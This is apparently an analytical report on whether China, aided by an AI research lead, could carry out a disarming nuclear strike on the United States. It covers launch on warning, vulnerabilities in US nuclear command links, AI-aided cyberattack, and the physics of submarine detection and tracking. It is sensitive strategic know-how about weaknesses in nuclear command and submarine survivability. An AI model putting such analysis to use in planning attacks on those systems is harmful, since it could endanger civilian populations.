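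In its March 2024 guidance, the Biden administration told the military to be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously. Kristensen and colleagues point out that this had been the plan for years, and that the guidance did not require the United States to achieve all its war aims against Russia and China at the same time.

Some analysts want a larger US nuclear force. Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy treats simultaneous conflicts as a central problem and argues that the debate over nuclear forces needs to catch up. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* reports that the congressional commission on strategic posture and some policy analysts think the weapons the United States plans to build may not be enough.

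The quickest way to enlarge the deployed force is to take warheads out of storage and put them on existing missiles. Each Minuteman originally carried three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But adding warheads to the silos would make them more attractive targets. At present an attacker would use 900 warheads to destroy at most 400. If the silos held 800, the same attack would destroy nearly as many warheads as it used. Adding warheads to submarines at sea would avoid this problem as long as the boats stayed hidden, although more warheads would be lost with each boat destroyed.

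### Firing before the warheads land

All of the arithmetic above assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the attack arrives. To launch them first, the United States would have to complete several steps in order:

- Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles, and radars later confirm that warheads are on the way.
- Officers assess the data and bring the president and senior advisers into a conference call.
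- The president, who alone can authorise a launch, picks an option and proves their identity with a code.
- The Pentagon or another command post sends a short encrypted order, which the launch crews verify.
- The missiles leave their silos and get far enough away to escape the explosions.

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. Crews can fire within minutes of a presidential decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Most of the uncertainty is about how long leaders would take to reach that decision. Pimpale assumes they would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and order a response, so they might have just enough time.

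Whether they would try is another matter. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1981 said the United States would not rely on launching irrevocably on warning alone, though it wanted Soviet planners to remain uncertain. In 1997 a National Security Council official said that US policy was to confirm actual nuclear explosions before retaliating. Pimpale thinks this is very probably still the policy. Hays is less sure, and says that US plans include firing on warning, firing after the first explosions and waiting until the attack is over. (Hays calls only the middle option "launch under attack", a narrower meaning than most officials give the term.)

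The ambiguity helps to deter an attack on the silos, though the option also carries a danger of hasty launch on a false alarm.

China could try to leave the United States less time to respond. The table compares the main ways of doing so with an ordinary missile attack. The flight times for submarine-launched missiles are Pimpale's estimates.

| Method | Time or warning | What China has |
|---|---|---|
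| Intercontinental missile from China | about 30 minutes' flight | deployed |
| Submarine missile fired from near the US coast | about 10 minutes to inland targets, under 5 to the coast | six submarines with missiles, usually close to home |
| Fractional orbital weapon | satellites can see the launch, but radars may miss the approach | tested in 2021 |
| Nuclear weapon kept in orbit | a few minutes at most | no public evidence of one |

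A submarine close to the coast could also shorten the missile's flight by firing on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter. Public accounts do not establish whether China has tested its submarine missiles this way. Kristensen and colleagues report that on 6 July 2026 China instead tested a missile, believed to be a JL-2, to its maximum range for the first time, and it flew more than 7,200 km into the Pacific.

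A fractional orbital weapon enters orbit but comes down before completing a full orbit, so it can approach from any direction. China tested such a system in July and August 2021. Most of the large US warning radars cover the northern approaches or the coasts, and Hays notes that the United States closed the southward-facing ones in Texas and Georgia. A weapon arriving from the south might therefore deprive leaders of the radar confirmation they want before trusting a satellite alarm. The Soviet Union developed a similar weapon during the Cold War but gave it up, partly because it was less accurate and carried less than an ordinary missile, drawbacks that also matter in an attack on silos. Kristensen and colleagues' count of Chinese forces in service includes no fractional orbital weapons.

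Keeping nuclear weapons in orbit permanently would shorten warning time the most, but it would violate the Outer Space Treaty. China would also need a great many weapons in orbit to attack 450 silos, and would have to hide their purpose for years.

The submarines are the most developed of these options, but they carry too few warheads. Even if all six crossed the Pacific undetected, their 72 warheads could attack only 36 silos, at two per silo. China would have to attack the other 414 with intercontinental missiles, which take about 20 minutes longer to arrive. If China fired everything at once, the submarines' warheads would explode first, giving the United States proof of a nuclear attack while most of its silos were still intact. If China timed all the warheads to land together, the intercontinental missiles would be visible for about 20 minutes before the submarines fired.

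China could reduce this problem with more and quieter submarines that carry several warheads on each missile. Building that fleet and getting it across the ocean unnoticed would depend more on shipbuilding and seamanship than on AI. Pimpale considers shortening US reaction time the least AI-dependent part of a disarming strike. It is also only one part, because launch on warning protects US silos, while US submarines do not need it.

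### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker might use its fastest missiles on the command system, hoping to delay a launch until its slower missiles reached the silos. Attacking the command system would take far fewer warheads than attacking the silos, but the United States has built in many backups. Hays describes hundreds of interconnected components, including satellites, ground stations, command posts and aircraft. A launch order would travel through them by several routes at once.

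Aircraft are the main backup to the fixed command posts. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 protected against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, can carry the president or other senior leaders. The smaller E-6B is a flying command post with a battle staff of about 20. It can also relay orders to submarines and launch the land-based missiles. Both depend on airfields and tankers, and must take off before the airfields are hit. According to Pimpale, the United States in 1991 stopped keeping its submarine relay aircraft in the air at all times. They would probably fly continuously again in a crisis, but a surprise attack in peacetime might catch them on the ground.

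Orders can reach the silos through buried cables, which Pimpale thinks an attacker would struggle to cut completely. Military communications satellites can also carry orders, on frequencies chosen to withstand the effects of nuclear explosions, but there are only about 11 of these satellites. China is developing weapons that could attack satellites, and the United States has begun to spread some military functions over larger numbers of smaller satellites. An attack on warning satellites would itself warn the United States, especially during a crisis.

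Submarines are the hardest to reach. Ordinary radio does not penetrate seawater, so they receive orders through very low frequency signals, which reach them underwater only when they are fairly near the surface. These signals can carry little more than a short coded order. The land transmitters are large fixed targets. The E-6B can take over by trailing a long wire antenna, but Pimpale puts its power at about a ninth of a land station's, which makes its signal easier to jam. He concludes that every link to the submarines is vulnerable and that an attacker could probably delay their response.

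However, a delayed launch order matters much less for submarines than for silos. A half-hour delay could leave the silos with no missiles to fire, but a submarine's missiles will still be there a week later. The United States could have weeks to repair a transmitter, launch another aircraft or use a surviving satellite. To prevent retaliation, China would have to block every communication route until it found the submarines or they ran out of supplies.

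Killing the president would not reliably prevent retaliation either. Hays writes that if the ground command posts stop working, classified procedures allow a senior officer aboard the airborne command post to direct nuclear operations. Earlier presidents also delegated some of their nuclear authority to military commanders in advance, though the present arrangements are secret. Pimpale guesses that transferring control would take 5 to 15 minutes and uses 10 as an overall estimate, but stresses that it is rough. A ten-minute delay could determine whether the silo missiles launched before they were destroyed, but it would make almost no difference to the submarines.

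It is less clear what a submarine crew would do if no order came. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if the government has been destroyed. Hays finds no public evidence that American captains carry anything similar. An attacker that counted on crews not retaliating without orders would be risking its cities without knowing the crews' procedures.

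Attacking the leadership could also make the war harder for the attacker to end. A nuclear explosion in Washington would kill a huge number of civilians and might kill the people who could agree to a ceasefire. The surviving commanders would have less reason to show restraint and perhaps no clear authority to negotiate.

### What AI-aided cyberattack could add

A cyberattack might delay a response without destroying anything. It could make warning data look unreliable, so that leaders waited for confirmation, or slow the messages between sensors, leaders and crews. A well-timed delay of a few minutes might keep the missiles in their silos until the warheads arrived.

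Pimpale thinks AI research would help an attacker more directly with cyberattacks than with any other part of disrupting a launch, because most of the work is done on computers. AI systems already find software flaws and develop ways to exploit them. A better submarine or satellite still has to be built and tested, so a country with a large AI lead might gain an advantage in cyberattack years before its lead produced new weapons.

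Much of the US nuclear command system is old, however, and Hays notes that its analogue equipment is less exposed to some modern forms of attack. Many of its computers are not connected to the internet, which helps protect them, but the Stuxnet worm reached isolated machines in Iran. The risk may grow as the United States replaces old equipment with digital systems, especially where new components connect to old ones. The SIPRI yearbook for 2026 describes growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into their nuclear command systems. If warning systems come to depend on AI, an attacker could try to mislead the AI as well as the officers who use it.

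US defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for flaws, and they have the designs and source code and don't need to hide the search. This would offset some of a Chinese lead, but perhaps not all if China's AI could find flaws that American AI missed. Repairs might also be slow because nuclear command systems have to pass rigorous certification.

China's greatest difficulty would be knowing whether the attack would work. It could practise on copies of individual components, but not on the real network without risking discovery. If the United States noticed an attempt, it could fix the flaw, look for related ones and put its forces on alert. A routine update could also remove a flaw that China had kept secret. Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole US system during a real crisis. Chinese planners, working from stolen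 or partial information, would be even less able to simulate it than the Americans who run it.

Having several routes for sending an order makes this uncertainty more serious. Suppose there were five separate routes, and China had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. If the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. Shared software could make several routes fail together, so the United States has good reason to keep some of them technically different. But China could not be sure beforehand which routes shared a weakness. If the attack failed, China's leaders would probably find out while their missiles were in the air and could not be recalled.

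## How submarines are detected and what AI adds

An attacker knows where silos and ports are, but it would have to find submarines at sea before destroying them. Finding a submerged vessel requires detecting some physical trace of it, and seawater hides most of the traces that radar and cameras pick up on land.

### Why navies listen

Seawater blocks the radio waves that radar uses because its dissolved salt conducts electricity. The waves drive small currents in the water and lose their energy as heat, usually within a few centimetres. Even the very low frequency signals that carry orders to submarines reach only tens of metres down, and they cannot form an image. Light, especially blue-green light, travels farther than radar waves, but water absorbs and scatters it too.

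Sound travels much farther through seawater. It moves at about 1,500 metres a second, and low-pitched sound loses little energy. In deep water, layers of different temperature and density can bend it into a channel where it travels for hundreds of miles. Pimpale describes how the US Navy used this channel in the Cold War to pick up Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed.

A nuclear submarine always makes some noise, because its reactor drives pumps, turbines and a propeller. Searchers using passive sonar listen for that noise without sending out a pulse, so they do not reveal themselves. In the 1980s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines by listening for them, trailing them and tapping communications. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

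Submarines have since become much quieter. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) cites a 2009 collision between a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as a sign of how hard modern submarines are to detect, even from another submarine. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects sound to remain the most important sign of a submarine's presence.

### The passive sonar equation

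Sonar engineers combine the things that decide whether a listener detects a submarine in one equation:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − (noise level − array gain) − detection threshold

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

- Source level (SL) is the loudness of the submarine, as if measured one metre away.
- Transmission loss (TL) is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar.
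- Noise level (NL) is the background of waves, shipping and animals around the sonar.
- Array gain (AG) is the benefit of combining many underwater microphones, which can favour sound from one direction over noise from all the others.
- Detection threshold (DT) is how strong the signal must be, relative to the remaining noise, before the operator or computer reports a submarine.

All of these are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 3 decibels doubles the power and adding 10 multiplies it by ten. Detection becomes likely when the signal excess is above zero.

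The transmission loss depends on distance. In deep open water, sound spreads spherically, and the loss at r metres is 20 log₁₀ r. Where the surface and seabed confine the sound, it spreads roughly cylindrically, and the loss rises only as 10 log₁₀ r. The loss in real oceans usually falls between the two.

Suppose a sonar can just detect a certain submarine at 10 km, and better processing lowers its detection threshold by 3 decibels. The sonar can then tolerate 3 decibels more transmission loss. Its range grows to about 14 km under spherical spreading (a factor of 10^(3/20), or 1.41) and about 20 km under cylindrical spreading (a factor of 10^(3/10), or 2).

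| Illustrative case | Range, spherical spreading | Range, cylindrical spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 km | 10 km |
| Processing improves by 3 decibels | 14 km | 20 km |
| Submarine becomes 3 decibels quieter | 7 km | 5 km |
| Both happen | 10 km | 10 km |

A gain of 3 decibels doubles or quadruples the area one sonar can cover. A navy would need roughly twice as many microphones to get the same gain from hardware. But source level and detection threshold count equally in the sonar equation, so making a submarine 3 decibels quieter cancels the gain.

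New software can reach a whole fleet in months, but much quieter machinery usually requires a new class of submarine. Stefanick expects design changes over the next 20 years to reduce detection ranges only slightly. Crews can immediately make a submarine harder to detect by slowing down. Stefanick reproduces a Chinese navy study that modelled how well US sonars would detect submarines near Japan's Miyako Strait. A ship's towed array would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at up to 49 km. A much longer array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km and a fast one at up to 90 km.

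Those figures vary widely mostly because ocean conditions vary. Off Hainan Island, small changes in direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. Under spherical spreading, 20 decibels changes the range tenfold, so a 3-decibel improvement from software is modest by comparison. Warming water may also favour submarines in the long term. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that it shortens sonar ranges in most of the areas it studied.

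### What machine learning does

Machine learning helps a sonar in three main ways. It can separate a faint signal from noise, for example by learning what a stretch of ocean normally sounds like and picking out a weak, steady tone that does not belong. It can classify a sound as a trawler, a whale or a particular type of submarine. It can also combine data from several sensors, so that signals too weak to count as a detection on their own are enough together. These gains mostly appear in the equation as a lower detection threshold. They do not change how loud the submarine is or how much its sound weakens on the way to the sonar.

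Fusion works best if the computer receives the raw data from every sensor before anyone decides whether there is a submarine. Stefanick explains that this keeps weak evidence that would be lost if each sensor reported only yes or no. But it requires sending a lot of data from undersea sensors, and communication under the sea is slow and can reveal a sensor's position.

AI could also direct the search. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, argues that it could predict where a submarine is likely to be next. A navy could then send its aircraft and drones there instead of reacting to each contact.

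The published results are more modest. Stefanick reports that neural networks often beat older classifiers when they have enough training data, and do best when combined with models of ocean physics. They still become less accurate as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and nobody has published a thorough test of how well they work as conditions change. *A survey on machine learning in ship radiated noise* (Hummel, van der Mei and Bhulai, 2024) treats background noise as a central problem because it depends so strongly on a highly variable environment. A network trained in one sea in July may do poorly in another in January. Anyone hunting American submarines also has trouble getting training data, because adversaries have the fewest recordings of the quietest boats.

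### Why false alarms swamp a wide search

Any detector can miss a submarine or report one that isn't there. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, and when submarines are very rare, false alarms soon outnumber misses.

Take an illustrative search of 30 million square kilometres for eight submarines. Divide the area into squares 10 km on a side, which gives 300,000 squares. Suppose a sensor network checks each square once, notices a submarine 90 per cent of the time, and raises a false alarm in only one empty square in a thousand. It will find 7.2 submarines on average and produce about 300 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

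(8 × 0.9) ÷ (8 × 0.9 + 299,992 × 0.001) ≈ 0.023

or about one in 43. If the network repeated the check every hour, it would produce some 7,200 false alarms a day. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 40,000 without the network missing any more submarines.

Fusion could make a real difference here. With a second, equally good kind of sensor whose errors are independent of the first's, the network could count only the squares where both raise an alarm. False alarms would then drop from 300 to 0.3, and the network would still find 6.5 submarines on average.

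Requiring alarms from both sensors has two drawbacks. The first is that a submarine escapes if either sensor misses it, so the chance of finding all eight falls from 43 to 19 per cent. Smarter software could soften this trade-off by weighing the evidence instead of requiring two alarms. The second drawback is harder to overcome. The other sensor must be able to detect a slow, deep submarine, and its errors must be independent of the first sensor's. A whale might fool both a sonar and a laser, and so might a decoy. Stefanick notes that a navy can make a simple decoy by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

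An attacker also has to keep track of the submarines it finds. A submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 314 square kilometres one hour after it is detected, and about 180,000 square kilometres after a day. Tracking software links successive detections into a path, but when there are many false alarms, it links the wrong detections. According to Stefanick, such software can lose its targets completely once false alarms become dense enough, even with unlimited computing power. More AI chips would not fix that problem, though better sensors or more frequent looks might.

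Stefanick also calculated how long ten attack submarines would take to find five missile submarines across 3 million square kilometres. The calculation favours the hunters by assuming that they detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms, meet no resistance and know which fifth of the area each target is in. They would still need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular submarine and a 77 per cent chance of finding all five. After 60 days the chance of finding all five would be about 10 per cent. Doubling the detection range, which takes a 3-decibel gain if sound spreads cylindrically, would cut the 180 days to 90, but a disarming strike would still need all the positions at the same moment.

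### Other ways to find a submarine

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 km. At those ranges, covering 30 million square kilometres at once would take about 950 to 3,800 ships. Because the sound has to travel out and back, a 3-decibel improvement adds only 19 per cent to the range under spherical spreading. Submarines carry coatings that absorb part of the pulse, and they can usually hear it from much farther away than the sonar can detect them, which gives them time to leave. Navies can make evasion harder by placing the receivers away from the transmitter, because the submarine can hear the pulse but doesn't know where the receivers are.

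Magnetic detectors pick up the distortion that a large steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Their range is around 1 km or less, because the distortion fades with the cube of distance. To reach 10 km, a detector would have to be a thousand times as sensitive. Quantum sensors, which measure fields through their effect on atoms or superconducting circuits, may provide some of that extra sensitivity. Pimpale cites a superconducting device developed in China in 2017 that could reportedly detect a submarine from 6 km. Stupples wrote in UK Defence Journal that quantum sensors could in theory reach tens of kilometres, especially if carried by swarms of drones.

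A more sensitive detector also picks up more background signals, including those from shipwrecks, solar activity and the aircraft carrying it. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT thesis, concluded that the sensors may well improve detection but are unlikely to destabilise deterrence, because targets are hard to distinguish from this background. Some recent progress has improved coverage rather than range. BGR's *A New Quantum Breakthrough Could End Submarine Stealth For Good* describes a Chinese drone-mounted sensor that uses rubidium atoms to remove blind spots near the equator, where the Earth's field runs parallel to the surface. Even with a dependable 6 km range, an aircraft flying at 400 km an hour would need about 260 days to sweep 30 million square kilometres once. A few hundred long-endurance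 drones could do it in a day or so, so cheap drones are at least as important to this method as better sensors.

Satellites carrying synthetic aperture radar, which forms images at night and through cloud, look for a submarine's effect on the sea surface because they cannot detect the submarine itself. The effect may be a slight hump in the water above the submarine or a wake spreading behind it. Lisman (2019), in *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, gives a hump height of 1.6 cm for an Ohio-class submarine 100 metres down and moving at 10 metres a second. The height depends roughly on the square of the speed, so at a quarter of that speed the hump would be about 1 mm, on a surface already covered in waves. The method is plausible, and wakes in layered water can be easier to spot than the hump. But Stefanick quotes a Chinese simulation which found that the chance of detection "decreases dramatically"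 when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Sharper images would not help much if the submarine has almost no visible effect on the surface.

Laser sounding, or lidar, measures laser light reflected from below the surface. Unlike wake detection, it works on a stationary submarine. Lisman gives its present limit as a depth of about 200 metres, and a Chinese project aims to reach 500. If clear water removed 3 per cent of the light in each metre, the pulse returning from 500 metres would be almost 90 million times weaker than from 200. Depth is not a complete defence, though, because a submarine that comes up to receive its orders may well be within 200 metres of the surface.

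Laser power is also a problem. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts to detect a submarine directly beneath its path. By the same calculation, searching a strip 10 km wide at 10-metre intervals would take about 2 megawatts. Clouds block the light altogether. Pimpale answers that an attacker can wait for good weather, but the attacker would need good weather in many places at once. If clouds covered half the ocean and the weather over each of eight submarines were independent, all eight would be under clear sky about one time in 256.

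Lisman also describes detecting submarines by the glow of plankton, which light up when disturbed. In 1918 this glow revealed a German submarine near Gibraltar, which Allied forces then sank. But whales and shoals of fish also disturb plankton, and little of the light from deep water reaches the surface.

Ordinary internet cables on the seabed can serve as microphones. Equipment on shore sends laser pulses down the optical fibre, and passing sound slightly strains the glass, which changes the light that scatters back. Stupples suggests that a single transoceanic cable could become an enormous listening device, but the sonar equation still limits its range. A 10,000 km cable that could detect submarines within 10 km on either side would cover 200,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the area in the example above. Cables would be more useful across narrow passages, as would the seabed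 arrays that governments and universities are now installing. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, writes that new sonar alone will not make the oceans transparent, partly because American submarines remain the quietest in the world.

Underwater drones could carry sensors to submarines, while fixed sensors have to wait for submarines to pass. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* argues that mobile sensors are ending the long period in which submarines could cross vast areas unnoticed. AI should help considerably, because a drone far from home has to navigate, avoid fishing nets and interpret the sounds it picks up without human help.

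A drone following a submarine would also have to keep up with it. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an advanced fuel system could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour. That would take about 12 days, while an American submarine patrol lasts 77 days on average. Drones could follow a submarine in relays, but each replacement would have to be close by when the previous drone ran low on fuel. If drones could signal one another quietly over no more than 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them at sea, plus more in transit and repair. Pimpale suggests using small nuclear power sources. Stefanick replies, in effect, that a drone with a sufficiently quiet reactor would be nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

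### The "transparent oceans" debate

Researchers looking at much the same technologies have made very different forecasts. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), from the Australian National University, is the most pessimistic full study of whether submarines can stay hidden. It concluded that the oceans will probably become transparent by the 2050s, and that efforts to hide submarines may not be able to keep up.

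They began with a two-day workshop of about a dozen scientists and defence specialists in May 2019. The group listed developments that could matter, such as new sensors, batteries, underwater communications and computing, and gave each an even chance of advancing far enough. Then they judged how strongly each would influence the others, giving fast-moving fields such as computing a 90 per cent link and steadier ones such as batteries 75 per cent. They added opinions from a sample of scientific papers, weighted by reliability, and used Intelfuze, a program for intelligence analysts, to combine everything into a forecast. In that forecast, transparency was "very likely" (about 90 per cent on their scale) without better hiding techniques and still "likely" with them.

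The method usefully makes every assumption visible, but the result depends heavily on those assumptions. The specialists gave advances in hiding a 75 per cent influence on the outcome, and ocean knowledge and sensor integration 90 per cent each, which made a result favouring detection likely from the start. They did not calculate whether any sensor would receive enough signal to detect a slow submarine at depth. The study is best read as a careful record of what one group of experts believed in 2019.

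Stefanick started with search theory and published measurements and asked what each sensor would have to achieve. He expects the protection of submarines to improve faster than the threat to them for the next 20 years. His main reason is that sensors, decoys and drones are much easier to install and maintain near home, where they protect a country's own submarines, than across a distant ocean. A worldwide detection network would also be conspicuous, and the other side could start jamming or deceiving it before it was finished.

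Stefanick's own account shows that the home-waters argument fits China and Russia, which guard their submarines in nearby seas, better than it fits the United States. American submarines mostly sail alone and depend on searches for them being impractical. If a new sensor made such searches practical, they would have fewer defences to fall back on, although Stefanick thinks the US Navy could adopt some of the same protective measures.

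Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only one combination, AI applied to passive sonar, would improve detection, and called the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". The sonar equation makes that plausible, because processing can recover a few decibels at a time, while ocean conditions often add or remove many more.

Pimpale agrees that better sonar would not be enough. He thinks the breakthrough would come from radar and laser satellites, because they can search the whole ocean without knowing roughly where to look. He thinks a country with a large AI lead could combine them with magnetic sensors, drones and better sonar to locate a rival's submarines within two to four years of a serious effort. He argues that most of the remaining work is software and simulation, which AI can speed up most. He also thinks neutrino detectors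 might prove unexpectedly useful, because nothing can shield the neutrinos that reactors emit. But a detector has to be enormous to catch many of them, and his hope depends partly on quantum effects that may not work.

Pimpale says that no single method would be decisive and that several face hard physical limits. He also says that radar detection of wakes threatens Chinese and Russian submarines in shallow water more than American ones in deep water. Detecting American submarines would therefore depend largely on lasers, which have the most trouble with depth and cloud. His estimate shows how quickly a country might build the satellites, but not that they would find a submarine cruising slowly 200 metres down.

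The forecasts disagree less than they appear to. Stefanick's 20-year period ends around 2045 and the Australian forecast is for the 2050s, so both could be right. They also use different standards. Bradbury and colleagues call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect large anomalous objects in it, while Stefanick asks whether a navy could identify submarines and follow them for weeks despite active deception. A sensor network might meet the first standard but not the second.

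The remaining dispute is about non-acoustic sensing. Sanchez and Stefanick think the known signals are too weak. Bradbury and colleagues expect new science to produce better sensors, while Pimpale expects AI to get more out of the known signals by combining them. Stupples, who thinks the oceans may become transparent as early as the 2030s, also relies on combining signals. The false-alarm arithmetic partly supports Pimpale and Stupples, since two independent sensors are far better than one. But the second sensor helps only if it can detect the submarine at all, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one that can do so reliably over a wide area of deep ocean.

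### Whether faster research would change the answer

Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. If AI made research ten times faster, would that still hold?

His ranking of the technologies probably would. AI cannot stop a magnetic field from fading with the cube of distance or make seawater clearer. It might discover a signal nobody has thought of, and the Australian group is right that forecasts of science more than a decade ahead have a poor record. But nobody can predict when an unknown discovery will arrive or whether it will favour the searcher.

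AI could shorten the time the United States has to adapt to better submarine detection. Ten improvements of 3 decibels each would multiply sonar range by about 32 under spherical spreading. The United States could respond with new submarines and new operating habits if those gains arrived over 30 years, but it could not replace its fleet in time if they arrived in three. Pimpale estimates that a new submarine would take five to seven years even with extensive help from AI, compared with a year or two for new satellites.

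Ten such improvements may not be available, because any given set of microphones and noise limits how well even the best software can detect a submarine. How close today's naval sonars are to that limit is secret, and it matters more than how intelligent the AI becomes. AI could multiply their range by ten if they are 20 decibels short of the limit, but it can add little if they are already within a few decibels of it.

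Research at sea would also be slower than research on a computer. An algorithm that works in simulation still has to work in winter storms, near shipping lanes and against a submarine that is trying to hide, and testing it requires ships and takes months. Even if China led in AI, the United States would keep an advantage because it can test the newest detection software on complete recordings of its own submarines, while China would have to use substitutes. The United States can use those tests to find out what gives its submarines away and then change their speed, depth or equipment.

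Even a big improvement in processing would help only where a sensor was close enough to receive the sound. With a detection range of 100 km, each sensor would cover about 31,000 square kilometres, so covering 30 million square kilometres would take nearly a thousand sensors. China would have to place them in the open Atlantic and Pacific, keep them working, and send their data back to China without the US Navy finding them.

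## Whether China could track and destroy US submarines on patrol

A sensor that detected an American submarine would show China only where it was at that moment, and the submarine would keep moving. China would still have to identify it, track it while finding the other submarines at sea, and get a weapon to each one before the crews could fire.

### After the first detection

Many submarines in the Pacific carry no long-range nuclear missiles. They include Russian and Japanese submarines and about half of the roughly 50 US attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines. If China could not distinguish these from the US submarines that do carry such missiles, it would waste weapons on the wrong targets and might even sink a Russian submarine.

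A detection may give only a rough position. During the Cold War, the United States built a network of seabed microphones called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). Even at its peak, SOSUS could place a submarine only within a radius of about 97 km, according to Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies. Patrol aircraft then had to search that circle of nearly 30,000 square kilometres.

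The area China would have to search grows quickly after it loses track of a submarine. If the submarine is moving at 5 knots (9.3 km an hour), six hours later it could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles (9,700 square kilometres). An aircraft flying 5,000 km from China at 600 km an hour would take more than eight hours to arrive.

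A ballistic missile would arrive much sooner, and a nuclear strike does not require the submarine's exact position. A submarine travelling at speed v for time t after the last contact could be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. If each warhead could sink any submarine within r kilometres, covering that circle would take at least (vt ÷ r)² warheads. The table uses a speed of 5 knots and an illustrative r of 5 km. The real r would depend on the warhead's yield and on the depths of the explosion and the submarine.

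| Time from last contact to explosion | Radius of the search circle | Area | Warheads needed for one submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.5 nautical miles | 20 square nautical miles | 1 |
| 1 hour | 5 nautical miles | 79 square nautical miles | 4 |
| 6 hours | 30 nautical miles | 2,800 square nautical miles | about 125 |
| 24 hours | 120 nautical miles | 45,000 square nautical miles | about 2,000 |

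Since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, this method would work only if China knew each submarine's position almost up to the moment of launch. If the positions were six hours old, attacking eight submarines would take about 1,000 warheads, more than China's stockpile. With a single position fix as imprecise as those from SOSUS, attacking even one submarine would take more than 370 warheads.

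China could avoid the problem by following each submarine closely, but this is hard to do in secret. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but only a rough distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre and take bearings from several places to locate the submarine. Stefanick explains that this works reliably over long periods only if the follower can move faster than its target while staying quiet. Several followers could share their bearings instead, but their messages might reveal their presence.

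Following every submarine would also take a large fleet. Navies usually need about three submarines to keep one on station, because the others are travelling or under repair. Trailing nine American boats would therefore take about 27 Chinese ones. Brookes (2026), the US Navy's director of intelligence, counts six Chinese nuclear-powered attack submarines and at least two more that carry cruise missiles. He expects China to have up to 80 submarines by 2035, about half of them nuclear-powered. China might then have enough boats to trail all nine, but few would be left for a war over Taiwan.

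A slower campaign would be easier in one respect, because China could sink submarines as it found them. Missile submarines on patrol rarely transmit, so the US Navy might not notice a loss for some time. But a sinking is loud, and in 2017 underwater microphones that monitor the nuclear test ban recorded the loss of the Argentine submarine *San Juan* from thousands of kilometres away. If US commanders suspected an attack, they could send more submarines to sea and move those already there, and the president might treat the loss as the start of a nuclear war.

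### What China is building

Most public evidence on China's submarine-hunting programmes concerns the waters near its coast. At a March 2026 hearing on undersea competition, Brookes told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China was building layered surveillance networks, including the Blue Ocean Information Network. That network combines fixed and floating platforms, buoys linked to satellites, underwater drones and sonar arrays. The equipment also measures temperature, salinity and currents, which helps sonar operators predict how sound will travel.

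The commission also heard about a broader programme known as "Transparent Ocean". Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, describes five layers:

- microphones and observatories on the seabed, connected by cables
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or underwater sound
- ships and aircraft
- ocean-observing satellites
- AI software that combines the data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain"

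If the system worked as intended, a faint sound on a seabed array could prompt the software to check the other sensors and send a drone or aircraft to investigate. Asia Times reports that the plans include underwater docking stations where drones could recharge without surfacing. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says the whole system, from the sensors to the algorithms, is still in development. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is so difficult.

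Erickson (2026), a professor at the US Naval War College, reports in *Statement for the Record* that Chinese shipyards have launched seven Dongjian-class surveillance ships since 2017 to listen for submarines over long distances. China also has a newer patrol aircraft, the KQ-200. But Erickson finds that the Chinese navy is much weaker at hunting submarines beyond the First Island Chain, the line of islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. It has fewer sensors there, too few patrol aircraft and limited means of supplying its forces. Chinese naval experts also think they know much less than the US Navy about ocean conditions.

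China's underwater drones could eventually reach much farther. Horowitz describes two designs about 40 metres long that China was testing in the South China Sea in late 2025. Their reported range is 18,500 km, nearly seven times the range in the Chinese calculation that Stefanick cites. The voyage from northern China to the submarine base in Washington state would use about 9,000 km of that. If the drone never returned, the remaining 9,500 km would let it follow a submarine at 5 knots for about 43 days of an average 77-day patrol. It would also have to be quiet and report its position without revealing itself. No public test has shown that a drone can do all this.

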